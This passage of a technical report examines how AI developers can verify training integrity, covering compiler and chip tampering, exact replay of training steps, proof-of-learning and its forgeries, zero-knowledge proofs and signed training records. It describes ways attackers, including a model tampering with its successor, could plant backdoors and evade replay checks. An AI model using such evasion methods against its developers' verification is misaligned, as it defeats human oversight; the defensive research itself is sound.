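Thompson's compiler copied its modification exactly. A model would have to pass on a learned behaviour through training, which is less reliable. If each new model had an 80% chance of inheriting the behaviour, the chance of it surviving five generations would be only 33% (0.8⁵). However, Thompson's code recognised fixed patterns and would have stopped working if programmers had rewritten the login program enough, while a capable model could adapt to changes in the training code.

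Thompson's compiler put its changes straight into the executable file and left the source clean, but a model that tampers with its successor by writing code or data leaves behind material that a company can store. Reviewers may be able to spot tampering in readable code, though the results with Phantom Transfer suggest that data is harder to review. A record of which model wrote each item would let the company remove everything a suspect model wrote and train again. Without that record, a company that discovered the problem might have to discard several generations of models and data.

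### Starting small or using a second toolchain

Programmers can rely less on old compilers by bootstrapping, which means starting from a program small enough for a person to inspect, using it to build a slightly larger one, and continuing until they have a full system. GNU Mes exists for this purpose, and Wheeler's page reports that it has again helped to halve the unreadable starting files for the operating system GNU Guix.

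A training stack can use this approach for Python and the open parts of PyTorch. But much of Nvidia's compiler and driver software comes only as compiled files, so a developer cannot rebuild it from source. The bootstrap also has to start on chips that nobody can read. Models have no equivalent of a tiny readable compiler, since a model small enough to understand would be useless for writing training data. The closest substitute would be a line of models whose data and code come from people and older, trusted systems. These models would probably be weaker than the company's main ones, and the company would have to pay for both.

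Diverse double-compiling uses a second toolchain to check an ordinary compiler, and it works because a correct result matches bit for bit. It can also check an open-source machine-learning compiler, but a match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. Chen and colleagues' attack would still work, because it needs a compiler that has not been tampered with.

Training the same model on another manufacturer's chips would provide a more independent check, but rounding differences mean that the resulting weights will not match exactly. The developer has to accept some difference, and an attacker can try to hide changes within it. Comparing the answers of two compiled versions of a finished model avoids this problem, but it finds a backdoor only if a checked request contains the trigger. If a developer checks 1% of requests, it has a 1% chance of catching a trigger that an attacker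 uses once. Checking every request this way would roughly double the cost of running the model.

Wheeler thinks the idea could in principle extend to chips, but there is no easy way to test whether two chips are identical. Chip designers may also be legally barred from seeing inside components they license from other companies. An X-ray technique reported in 2019 might eventually let manufacturers compare a finished chip with its design without destroying the chip.

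A company could label data with two models from unrelated families and have people review the disagreements. If two honest models disagreed on 5% of a million labels, reviewers would have 50,000 disagreements to read and could easily miss a few dozen malicious labels among them. The check is more useful for small, sensitive datasets, such as the examples used to train a poison filter.

### Who could use these attacks

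An outsider would have to break in to alter a company's compilers or chips, so the realistic route is to publish something the company installs, such as a model whose backdoor appears after compilation or a counterfeit tool like XcodeGhost. A laboratory that trains its own main model is still exposed if it uses openly available models as filters or judges. It can reduce the risk by inspecting those models' graphs, compiling the models itself, and testing the compiled versions. Clifford and colleagues advise users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that they cannot verify.

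A patient insider who maintains the company's own version of a machine-learning compiler is in the position closest to Thompson's. Requiring several people to authorise changes to the compiler's source and having another team rebuild it on separate machines would block the simplest attacks, and diverse double-compiling would catch an attack that copied itself. A branch inserted into the model's design is harder to stop because many reviewers miss it. An AI agent with the same job could try the same attacks faster, so the rules on who may approve an agent's changes should also cover the build system.

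A state has the best chance at the lowest levels, because it can recruit people at a chip designer or obtain a manufacturer's signing key. Signed firmware and measured boot offer little protection if the manufacturer is compromised. If a company buys chips from two suppliers, repeats important work on both and investigates any differences, the state would have to compromise both suppliers. The published hardware attack worked on a tiny model, so it is uncertain how much a state could gain from a dormant circuit in a frontier training cluster. Tampering with firmware or recruiting an engineer may be easier than planting such a circuit.

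## Can repeating a training run reveal tampering?

A company that has recorded all the inputs to a training run can repeat part of the calculation and check the result. This can expose undeclared changes, such as a data loader that adds 250 documents after the manifest check, or an edit to a checkpoint halfway through the run. Rounding differences between chips have long made such checks unreliable, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers found ways to remove many of these differences.

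Suppose a team wants to check steps 4,001 to 4,100 of a run, where a step is one update of the weights from one batch of data. The team needs the checkpoint saved after step 4,000, the data for those steps in their original order, the code and configuration, and the seeds (the numbers a program uses to generate its random choices). The checkpoint must also include the running averages that the training algorithm keeps between steps. The team repeats the 100 steps and compares the hash of the result with the one the original run recorded after step 4,100. The original run should write its hashes to an append-only log during training, because someone who can rewrite the record can make it match a tampered model.

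### Why honest runs disagree

The rounding errors that some compiler attacks exploit also affect training, because they can make a sum depend on the order in which its numbers are added. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. Adding 0.000001 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the addition rounds the small number away. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.000001.

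A GPU splits a long sum among hundreds of processing units, and in fast software each unit adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can vary between runs. When Qiang and colleagues repeated one such calculation ten times with the same inputs, the largest difference in any gradient value averaged 0.00024 or 0.00049, depending on the type of model.

Repeated runs can also differ because some libraries time several versions of an operation and use the fastest, which may not be the same one next time. Using more chips splits the sums at different points, and network software may combine the parts in a different order. Chips from different makers also round differently. Apple's GPUs, for example, treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while Nvidia's normally keep them.

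These differences can grow during training. According to *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026), a 2020 study by Pham and colleagues found that such effects alone changed accuracy by up to 2.9% between otherwise identical runs.

### Making a run repeat exactly

A run is easiest to repeat on the same kind of machines, arranged in the same way, where software can force every sum into a fixed order. In one widely used program for attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, fixing the order slows the gradient calculation by up to 37.9%. Qiang and colleagues rearranged the work so that this calculation ran up to 1.28 times as fast, which sped up whole models by about 5%. Nvidia's Megatron Core training software now repeats runs exactly with about 2% overhead, according to a comparison in *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

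Companies already repeat calculations to find faulty chips that corrupt results without crashing. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes running the same training on different servers and comparing the results, after switching off the fast attention software and the automatic choice between versions of an operation. Meta's *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes a check that repeats steps during production training, compares results across the GPUs in a server, and removes the server if one GPU's results differ from the rest. Neither system looks for attackers, but a chip that had been tampered with would also stand out if it were the only one altering results.

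Repeating a run on different hardware is harder because the results of calculations can differ slightly between machines. Srivastava and colleagues proposed controlled rounding in 2024. Each machine calculates with extra digits and then rounds, which removes most of these differences. Two machines can still round in different directions when a value is close to the boundary. For example, if one gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The original machine therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the second machine rounds them the same way.

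Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, instead make every machine add numbers in the same order. Multiplying two matrices produces a grid of separate sums, so their library, RepOps, can calculate different sums in parallel while always adding the terms within each sum in the same order. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, extended this to a whole cluster and trained a model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can repeat any of the 80,957 training steps on an ordinary Nvidia GPU, CPU or Apple computer and get the same bits.

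CertiSum makes totals the same regardless of the order in which numbers are added. It works with 4-bit numbers, which are small whole-number multiples of a shared unit. Whole numbers give the same total in any order, as long as the computer has room to store the total without rounding. CertiSum checks whether this holds for each sum and recalculates the doubtful ones exactly. In one test, 99.2% of the sums needed no extra room. With CertiSum, 200 training steps of an 8-billion-weight model were identical on AMD and Nvidia chips. With the vendors' usual software, the model's measured error differed between the chips from the first step onward, by as much as 20%.

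| Method | Repeats exactly on | Extra training time | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | The same chips in the same arrangement | About 2% | Not given in the comparison |
| Controlled rounding | Different GPUs | 20–40%, plus 18 MB of records per step | 1.5 billion weights |
| RepOps, Arun and colleagues | Different Nvidia GPUs | 67% on a data-centre GPU, 374% on an older one | Full training of a model with about 1 billion weights, on one GPU |
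| OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues | Nvidia, Apple and ordinary processors | About 5 times as long in total | A full run on 48 GPUs |
| CertiSum, Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and Nvidia | 12–61% for larger inputs, compared with inexact 4-bit training | 14 billion weights for speed, on up to four GPUs |

A company that trains on one vendor's chips could already replay 1% of a run for about 3% more computing, if Megatron Core's figure holds at the company's scale. The replay would need the same arrangement of chips, so it would occupy the company's training cluster for about a day if the original run took 100 days. Replaying on another vendor's chips takes much more computing, and nobody has published a test of it on thousands of chips.

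### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program or person scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These answers are training data that did not exist before the run, so a replay has to either reproduce them or read them from a record.

Even a model set to choose the most likely token every time can give different answers to the same prompt, because a server processes prompts in groups and the group's size changes the order in which numbers are added. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts how the company Thinking Machines Lab fixed this in September 2025 and got identical output from 1,000 repeated runs, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. The team behind the SGLang server software cut the slowdown to about 34% and, with the slime project, made reinforcement learning runs fully reproducible. *Deterministic Inference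 across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which the program that generates the answers and the program that trains on them calculate different probabilities for the same text.

Many large runs are also asynchronous, meaning that thousands of workers generate answers with slightly outdated weights while training continues. The trainer uses answers as they arrive, so network delays affect what the model learns, even if every calculation is exact. Nobody seems to have demonstrated a full replay of such a run. A company could instead log every answer, the version of the weights that produced it, its score and the training step that used it. A verification team could then repeat the weight updates from the log and, separately, regenerate a sample of answers to check that nobody had edited them. If a worker used a web search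 or another live tool, the log would also need the tool's output.

### How many steps to replay

Replaying everything would double the computing bill, so a company would normally check a random sample. Suppose an attacker alters k steps and the verification team replays each step with probability q. The chance that the team skips a particular altered step is 1 − q, and the chance that it skips all k is (1 − q)^k. The chance that it replays at least one is therefore

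1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Altered steps | 1% replayed | 5% replayed | 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 25 | 22% | 72% | 93% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 250 | 92% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that replaying an altered step always exposes it, which requires exact repetition, and that the attacker cannot predict which steps will be sampled. The team should therefore choose the sample only after the run has logged its hashes.

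The chance of catching tampering also depends on how the altered steps are spread out, because a replay has to start from a saved checkpoint. OPEN-1B's developers saved one every 100 steps. If a team replays whole blocks of 100 steps, the k in the formula is the number of altered blocks. An attacker who alters 250 consecutive steps affects only three or four blocks, so replaying a 1% sample of blocks would catch the tampering 3% or 4% of the time, compared with 92% if the 250 steps were in separate blocks.

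### Packing the tampering into a few steps

An attacker who knows the formula will want to alter as few steps as possible. Each step in OPEN-1B's main training phase processed about 4.7 million tokens. The 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor in the 2025 pre-training experiments total about 420,000 tokens, so all of them would fit into one step. Checking a 1% sample of steps would have only a 1% chance of detecting that attack. The attack might not work, however. Those experiments scattered the documents through the corpus, so they do not show what would happen if all of them were in one step.

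Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) give some evidence in *OVIG* that a small share of steps is enough for a narrow attack. They picked ten predictions in each of two models and used 100 of 10,000 training steps to change each one. All 20 attempts succeeded, and overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. But changing one prediction is much easier than planting a dependable backdoor.

Later training may also erase the change. Jia and colleagues saw this happen to early backdoors in a small image model, in experiments described below. An attacker would therefore prefer to tamper with the last steps of the run, when little training is left to undo the damage. The team can respond by always replaying the final steps. It can also replay short fine-tuning runs in full, since these use little computing compared with pre-training.

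A weight swap in the middle of a run changes all the weights at once. The team can detect it without a replay if the run logs a hash of the weights at the end of each step and again at the start of the next, because the two hashes won't match. An attacker who controls the logging could disguise the swap as one very large training step, so some earlier verification schemes replay the stretches in which the weights changed most. An attacker who makes smaller changes to avoid this probably has to tamper with more steps, which makes a random sample more likely to include one.

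### Comparing several cloud providers

A company that trains a model on rented computers may not control the chips or software, and the provider could be the attacker. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which several providers repeat part of the training and the results are compared, without requiring exact repetition.

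1. The client chooses a main provider and divides the run into sub-runs of, for example, 2,000 steps.
2. For randomly chosen sub-runs, the client sends the same starting weights, data and instructions to the other providers.
3. It measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves. The default measure, Zest, hides parts of test images and compares how the models' answers change.
4. Honest models should differ only by chance, so the client looks for the tightest cluster of differences.
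5. A statistical test checks whether the main provider's model fits that cluster.

Jia and colleagues simulated 16 providers, eight honest and eight malicious, each malicious one with a different backdoor. Over 15 experiments with different settings, the method judged 239 of 240 providers correctly, or 99.6%. The paper's summary describes this as the share of malicious providers identified, but the detailed results show that the method caught all 120 malicious providers and wrongly failed one honest provider.

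The models were small image classifiers, except in one test with a text classifier. In that test, the method judged all five providers correctly. Zest works only for classifiers, so checking a chatbot this way would need a different measure. The method also worked poorly when the team raised the learning rate (the size of each weight update) tenfold, because honestly trained models then differed too much from one another.

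The method's main assumption is that malicious providers do not cooperate. If they all return the same poisoned model, their results form a tight cluster of their own. The method still worked when five of 15 simulated providers cooperated, but Jia and colleagues expect many errors once cooperating attackers equal or outnumber honest providers. Even without cooperation, the method needed about six honest providers to stay above 95% accuracy.

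Repeating sub-runs is also expensive for what it covers. In one set-up with 45 sub-runs, repeating one of them on 15 other providers adds a third to the cost of training but has only a 2.2% chance of covering a backdoor planted in a single sub-run.

Comparing training runs is a much stronger check when they can be repeated exactly. In Verde, two providers train the same model and a referee settles any disagreement. The providers first compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the step where their results diverge, then compare hashes within that step to find the operation responsible. The referee repeats only that operation. With 20 checkpoints at each stage of the search, each provider repeats less than 6% of the run. Verde needs only one honest provider, compared with about six in the other method. Because the referee acts only when results differ, Verde misses tampering if every provider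 returns the same false result.

Su and colleagues allow small differences in the gradients between the original run and the replay. They ran honest training on ten types of GPU, recorded how far the gradients differed, and set the limit at three times that amount. The provider has to commit to hashes of its saved states before a random draw picks which stretches of training a committee will replay. In the stretches they checked, the replay caught every dropped batch, reused gradient, undeclared drop in precision and altered input they tried. When they reused a limit under different settings, honest work failed the check at most 1.1% of the time. They estimate that replaying 5% of a million-step run with a five-member committee would require 14.3% more computation.

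They also tested an attacker who keeps each change just small enough to pass. This attacker changed 64% of the chosen predictions in a 4-billion-weight language model when they used their own version of Jia and colleagues' method with seven providers, and none when they used OVIG's limit. But in OVIG's main tests they trained only about 25 million of the model's weights, and OVIG relies partly on financial deposits to discourage cheating. The deposit in the 5% example was about $493, which might deter a provider trying to save on computing but not an intelligence service.

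### Honest data in a chosen order

Jia and colleagues note that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by reordering clean training examples. With millions of these examples to choose from, the attacker may be able to assemble batches whose combined gradients move the weights roughly as poisoned examples would. Every example still matches its hash, so the data manifest does not reveal the attack.

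A replay that copies the data order from the training log will reproduce any backdoor planted through that order, and its result will match the original. To prevent this, the verification team has to compute the order itself, using a fixed rule that leaves no room for choice. In OPEN-1B, the order depends only on the training seed and the list of data. An insider could still try many seeds and keep the most useful one, so the company should generate the seed from a public random number after signing the manifest.

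### What a matching result leaves open

A perfect match shows that the recorded recipe produced the recorded weights, within the steps that the team replayed, but not that the recipe was safe. If someone had put the Phantom Transfer examples into a signed fine-tuning dataset, every replay would produce the same biased model. Replays would also reproduce the effects of a malicious reward that two people had approved. Donaghy and colleagues say that their audit can rule out undisclosed data but does not remove a model's biases.

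Repeating a run also won't reveal a flaw in software that both runs share, such as a malicious package or a tampered compiler. OPEN-1B has a version of this problem because auditors can repeat its calculations but rely on the developer's proprietary library of reproducible operations to do so.

Replaying a training run on another vendor's chips would expose a dormant circuit or tampered firmware that affects only one maker's products. This works best with exact arithmetic, because an exact sum has only one correctly rounded answer. A second team could then write its own software for the other chips and still expect identical weights, as in diverse double-compiling. Writing and maintaining two fast training systems would be expensive, so a company might replay only a few hundred randomly chosen steps on the other chips.

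A separate team should also run the replay, because an engineer who prepares both runs can put the same change into each. The team should rebuild the software from reviewed source code, load the data from its own copy and keep secret which steps it will replay. It also needs a rule for mismatches, because hardware can cause them without any tampering. In one training job with about 32,000 GPUs, numerical faults, including silently corrupted results, caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. A dishonest engineer could easily blame a mismatch on a bad chip, but the team can test that claim by repeating the step on other machines, since a random fault is unlikely to occur twice.

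### What each attacker would face

Replay does not help against an outsider who posts poisoned text on the web, because the text becomes part of the declared data. It may catch an outsider who breaks in and alters a running job, if they cannot also change the logs.

Repeating a training run is most useful against a patient insider who makes changes outside the approved recipe. If the team can repeat steps exactly and checks 1% of them, an insider who alters 250 scattered steps has about an 8% chance of escaping detection. Someone who needs to alter only a few steps is much more likely to escape, unless the team also replays the final steps and those with the largest weight changes. Most insiders would do better to poison the approved data, because a replay uses the same data and would not reveal the tampering.

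A state could hide an attack from a repeated run by recruiting people on both teams or by tampering with a library or chip that both runs use. Using separate software and another vendor's chips for the second run would force the state to compromise two systems in ways that produce the same weights. CertiSum makes that check possible at small scale, but a state that can poison the declared data would not need to defeat it.

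## Can a developer prove which data produced a model's weights?

A company's own verification team can replay a training run because it has the data, the code and suitable chips. A regulator or customer who wants to know how someone else trained a model usually has none of these. Several research groups have therefore designed records that the trainer keeps during the run and that a verifier can check with much less work than retraining the model. Such records would also help inside a company if the engineers running the training job could not falsify them.

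The proposals differ mainly in what the verifier has to trust, which may be a tolerance for rounding errors, a group of checkers, a piece of mathematics, a hidden program or a chip.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a scheme that many later ones build on.

1. The trainer draws the starting weights at random from a standard distribution and records which one. A trainer who starts from an existing model has to supply that model's own proof as well.
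2. The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps.
3. For each step, the trainer records which examples were in the batch, a signature of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
4. The trainer encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a time stamp, so that nobody else can claim it later.
5. The verifier tests whether the starting weights really look random.
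6. For each pass through the data, the verifier picks the stretches between checkpoints in which the weights changed most.
7. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of a stretch, repeats the k steps and compares the result W′ with the trainer's next checkpoint W.

The verifier accepts the stretch if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ,

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance for rounding differences.

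To choose δ, Jia and colleagues compared the error from repeating training with the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated single training steps of a small image classifier, the error was about 0.1% of that distance. When they repeated all 78,000 steps in a row, with the same starting weights and the same batches, it was 95.5%, so the repeated model was almost as different from the original as an independently trained one. The verifier therefore has to repeat training in short stretches, each starting from one of the trainer's own checkpoints.

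The test of the starting weights is meant to stop a thief from claiming that a stolen model was a lucky random start. The small classifier's weights failed the test after an average of seven training steps, when the model was still barely better than guessing.

Storage is a practical obstacle. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes, so 800 checkpoints would need 1.6 petabytes. The training algorithm's running averages would add more.

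### Why faked records passed

The scheme was meant mainly to settle ownership disputes. If someone steals a model, the real owner can produce a training record that the thief supposedly cannot. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the finished weights to a plausible record would take at least as much work as training, but they tested this only against attacks they had thought of.

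Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, found a way to forge a proof of training with less computation. The attacker draws random starting weights from the permitted distribution, then rearranges them into the same rank order as the stolen model's weights, so that the largest value sits where the stolen model has its largest weight, and so on. This brings the start as close as possible to the stolen model. The attacker then fills the gap with fake checkpoints along a straight line, each closer to the next than the tolerance δ. Finally, the attacker makes invisible changes to the training images until training on them hardly moves the weights. A verifier who loads a fake checkpoint and repeats the training steps ends up almost where they started, which is within δ of the next fake checkpoint.

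Honest training took 78,000 gradient computations, one per step. Each fake step took 31, so a fake record with 2,000 steps took 62,000. In timed tests on one set of images, fake records with between 1,000 and 4,000 steps passed and took less time to produce than training took.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included the scheme's inventors, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this attack depended on generous settings. Zhang and colleagues had used 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10% of the distance between independent models on one dataset. When Fang and colleagues cut both figures to a tenth, the attack no longer worked. The verifier chooses these settings, so a strict verifier could have stopped the attack.

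Fang and colleagues then found a simpler attack that strict settings did not stop. It again uses fake checkpoints along a straight line, but the attacker also claims to have trained with a learning rate close to zero. The data can be random, and no training is needed. Suppose the tolerance is 0.008, and a weight is 1.000 in one checkpoint and 1.005 in the next. With a learning rate near zero, the verifier's replay leaves the weight at 1.000. The difference of 0.005 is within the tolerance, so the step passes. After 200 such steps, the weight has moved by 1.000. In the experiments, fake records passed even when the verifier checked every update.

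Another attack exploits the rule that the verifier checks only the stretches of training with the largest weight changes. If the verifier checks five stretches in each pass through the data, the attacker does five stretches of real training with a high learning rate and fakes the rest. The verifier then always picks the five real ones. Choosing stretches at random would defeat this version.

The tolerance admits the fakes because it has a fixed size, whereas honest updates vary in size. Any movement smaller than δ looks like rounding error. Fang and colleagues suggest comparing the error with the updates themselves. If g is the change the trainer claims and g′ is the change the verifier gets, the verifier accepts the step only if

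‖g − g′‖ < min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖),

where ‖g‖ is the size of the change. In the example, g is 0.005 and g′ is about 0, so the difference is larger than the smaller change and the step fails. This rule stopped every attack known at the time, but Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop new ones. Exact repetition, where a trainer can afford it, removes the need for any tolerance.

### A cheater who pays full price

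The definition of a successful attack in this debate does not suit tampering. Jia and colleagues count a fake proof as a dishonest spoof only if producing it takes less computation than honest training. That makes sense for ownership, because a thief who has to do as much computation as honest training gains little from the theft.

Someone who tampers with a model may want to hide which data trained it. For example, an insider might add 250 poisoned documents to a run and want a record that shows only the approved data. The company is already paying for the run, so the expense of training doesn't deter the insider. An intelligence service might pay for ten runs to get one convincing record. To protect integrity, a developer needs records that are infeasible to forge at any price the attacker could afford, which is much harder than making forgery more expensive than training.

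A tamperer can also exploit the tolerance by training on the declared data but pushing the weights a little towards the behaviour they want at each step, always staying within δ. The small-change attack that Su and colleagues used to test OVIG works this way. It beat proof-of-learning even when the verifier compared the weights after every step.

### Looking for traces of the data

A verifier can also look for signs that the model was trained on the declared data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) bases a test on the fact that a language model temporarily memorises text it has just trained on. A checkpoint should be unusually good at predicting the documents that the trainer says were used most recently. If it is not, the trainer may have skipped them or used them at a different time.

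Checking the checkpoints for traces of each declared document is reasonably fast, but it tests only the documents on the list. If a trainer declares 10,000 documents and secretly adds 250, the checkpoints still show traces of all 10,000, so the record passes. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) compared this method with their own and found that it had low detection rates for added data. Since poisoning usually involves adding data, the test is a weak defense against it. It is better suited to catching a trainer who leaves out declared data.

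OVIG, the replay check from Su and colleagues, compares gradients because training software often clips or scales a gradient before applying it, so a deviation may not show in the weights. It compares a profile of differences, from the smallest to the largest, because one overall figure can hide a large change in a few places. The provider needs to keep evidence only every 2,000 steps, which cut storage about 2,000-fold in a test with a 4-billion-weight language model. Honest steps failed the check at most 0.433% of the time when the settings stayed the same.

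The small-change attack also beat the memorisation test in at least one setting. OVIG withstood it, but its protection depends on the honesty of most of the checking committee and of whoever measured the normal differences between chips. Su and colleagues also leave out attacks on the running averages that the training algorithm keeps between steps.

### Proving each step with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party (the prover) convince another (the verifier) that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, give three requirements: an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, and the exchange reveals only that the statement is true. In practice, the second requirement usually holds only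 against provers with limited computing power.

A proof of training would show that a particular program, run on data with a particular hash, produced weights with a particular hash. A company could then prove to a regulator which dataset it used without handing over the data or the weights.

It may seem odd that anyone can check a huge calculation without repeating it. A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1979 shows how random questions make this possible. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so suppose a trainer claims that

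(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 51),

where a semicolon separates the rows. The last number should be 50. The verifier picks a random column of numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying the second matrix by this column gives 17 and 23, and multiplying the first matrix by that result gives 63 and 143. If the claim were true, multiplying the claimed answer by 1 and 2 would also give 63 and 143, but it gives 63 and 145. For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the full product takes a trillion multiplications by the ordinary method and this check takes 300 million.

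Modern proof systems use related techniques. The prover first fixes every number in the calculation with a commitment, a short fingerprint that it cannot later match to different numbers. It then answers random questions, which it would almost certainly fail if the calculation were false. One widely used technique, sumcheck, turns a claim about the sum of roughly a billion terms into 30 short rounds of questions.

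Checking such a proof takes seconds or less, but producing one takes a great deal of computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) collect the published figures in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. One system proves LoRA fine-tuning steps, which change only a small add-on to the model. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, it needs 122 to 249 seconds per step on one data-centre GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks. Another system reportedly takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, and can combine the proofs of all the steps into one certificate.

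Proving full training is harder, because every weight changes at each step. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million weights. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving one update of a trillion-weight model would take about a day.

Xia and colleagues explain why the proof takes so many computing resources. It has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one LoRA step of a 7-billion-weight model, this means allocating about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, one layer at a time. The arithmetic also uses whole numbers that can be 256 bits wide, while AI chips are fastest with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

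Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that proofs are feasible for even the largest training runs. Liu and Sharma describe the paper as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware. Xia and colleagues also see room for faster hardware, but they found that only three of 20 representative accelerators for such proofs had any published test on a machine-learning model, and all three used image networks. For now, it is practical for a company to prove a short fine-tuning run but not months of pre-training.

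Even a valid proof may establish less than it seems to. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so the proof describes the real run only if the trainer used the same arithmetic. A proof of LoRA steps also takes the base model as given, so it does not rule out a backdoor already in that model. And some systems labelled as proofs of training show only that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, not which data it was trained on.

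### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma wanted a record with low enough overhead to keep during ordinary training. They had in mind dishonest or careless researchers, such as a team that trains on questions from the test whose results it reports. A program running alongside the training job records each step as follows.

1. Before the step, it records short fingerprints of the weights, of the training algorithm's running averages, and of the batch of data.
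2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and running averages.
3. It hashes these records together with a one-time number for the run. The result decides whether to replay the step, which happens 1% of the time.
4. If the step comes up, the program repeats it from a saved copy and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, which also contains the hash of the previous record, and replaces the signing key with a new one.

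Step 5 creates a hash chain, so changing an old record would break every later link. Each key signs only one record, so someone who steals the current key cannot use it to rewrite earlier records. In step 3, the trainer has already committed to the result before learning whether the program will check it. The verifier later confirms, without having to train anything, that the chain is intact, that each step starts from the state in which the previous one ended, and that the final weights match the last record.

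Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program uses a sketch, a much smaller set of numbers computed from the weights. It multiplies each row of a weight matrix by a few fixed columns of numbers and hashes the results. For example, if a row has the weights 3, 1, 2 and 5, and every number in a column is 0.5, the sketch of the row is 0.5 × (3 + 1 + 2 + 5) = 5.5. If an attacker changes the 3 to a 4, the sketch becomes 6. To keep it at 5.5, the attacker must also change at least one other weight, for example by lowering the 1 to 0.

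Liu and Sharma prove that, with randomly chosen columns, a change that leaves the sketch of a row unchanged must alter more weights in that row than there are columns. With 400 columns, an attacker would have to change at least 401 weights. The program also records the exact values of some randomly chosen weights, and changing that many weights is likely to alter one of them.

In a test on a model with 100 million weights, researchers tried to change the model's answers to chosen text while keeping the sketch the same. The sketch exposed every altered model they report, even when they restricted the changes to directions that it ignores in theory. The changes that came closest to escaping detection had less effect on the model's answers. The test covered one small model and one style of attack, so a cleverer attacker might do better.

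The data fingerprints let a verifier check later whether the trainer used a particular text. For each batch, the program fingerprints every run of L consecutive tokens. If the tokens are 4, 7, 2 and 9 and L is 3, the runs are 472 and 729, and their fingerprints could be the remainders after division by 97, which are 84 and 50. Real fingerprints use a much larger divisor. A company that discovers a poisoned document could search its old records to find which models trained on it. The match must be exact, so the search would miss a reworded copy.

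Liu and Sharma also limit the length of the training program, because a trainer could otherwise hide data inside it and declare a harmless dataset. Even the two megabytes of text that planted a simple backdoor in the 2025 experiments would stand out in a program of normal length.

The record added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use for a model with about 2 billion weights, split across two GPUs. Replaying 1% of the steps should add about 1% to training time, so most of the extra time probably goes to fingerprinting and copying, and a company could check more steps without slowing training much further. The team measured this over 100 million tokens, whereas a model of that size would normally train on about 40 billion. Nobody has published a test on thousands of GPUs.

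Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of poisoning large enough to matter, but they spread the tampering evenly over the run. If an attacker puts it all in one step, the verifier has only a 1% chance of replaying that step, as with any random 1% sample. Their proof also requires the verifier to allow only one attempt per run and count an abandoned run as a failure. An attacker who alters 100 steps escapes 37% of the time, so with free restarts they could succeed after about three tries. A company would still need a way to allow honest restarts, since a large job can break down hundreds of times.

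The replay runs on the trainer's own chips and software libraries, which avoids most rounding differences but misses tampering in either.

Liu and Sharma explicitly assume that the trainer cannot copy, imitate or modify the program that keeps the record. This is the weakest assumption, because the program runs on the trainer's machine and holds secret signing keys. A trainer who extracted the keys could sign a false record. The paper's formal proof assumes a cryptographic system that proves the program ran correctly. Such a system would be slow, so the version they timed relies on white-box cryptography, which tries to hide a key inside a program even from someone who can read every instruction.

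The technique's history gives some reason to doubt that the new program is secure. Liu and Sharma cite a 2003 design by Chow and colleagues, but Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi showed how to extract that design's key in 2004. The new program may not share that weakness, but it has not yet faced years of attempts to break it. It is also only meant to withstand trainers with ordinary user access to the machine, and an insider who administers the servers has more access than that.

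### Secure chips and a cheap way to open them

Another way to protect the signing key is to put it in a chip. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. As in measured boot, the processor hashes the program as it loads. It then signs a report of the hash with a key that stays inside the chip, a process called attestation. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, starting with the H100, can extend the protected area to AI calculations.

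For training, the protected program would check the data against its manifest, run the training code, hash the resulting weights and sign a statement linking them. Xia and colleagues describe this approach as fast, but it requires trusting the chip maker and the protected program.

In autumn 2025, research teams published three physical attacks on this kind of protection. Each used a small device inserted between the processor and its memory.

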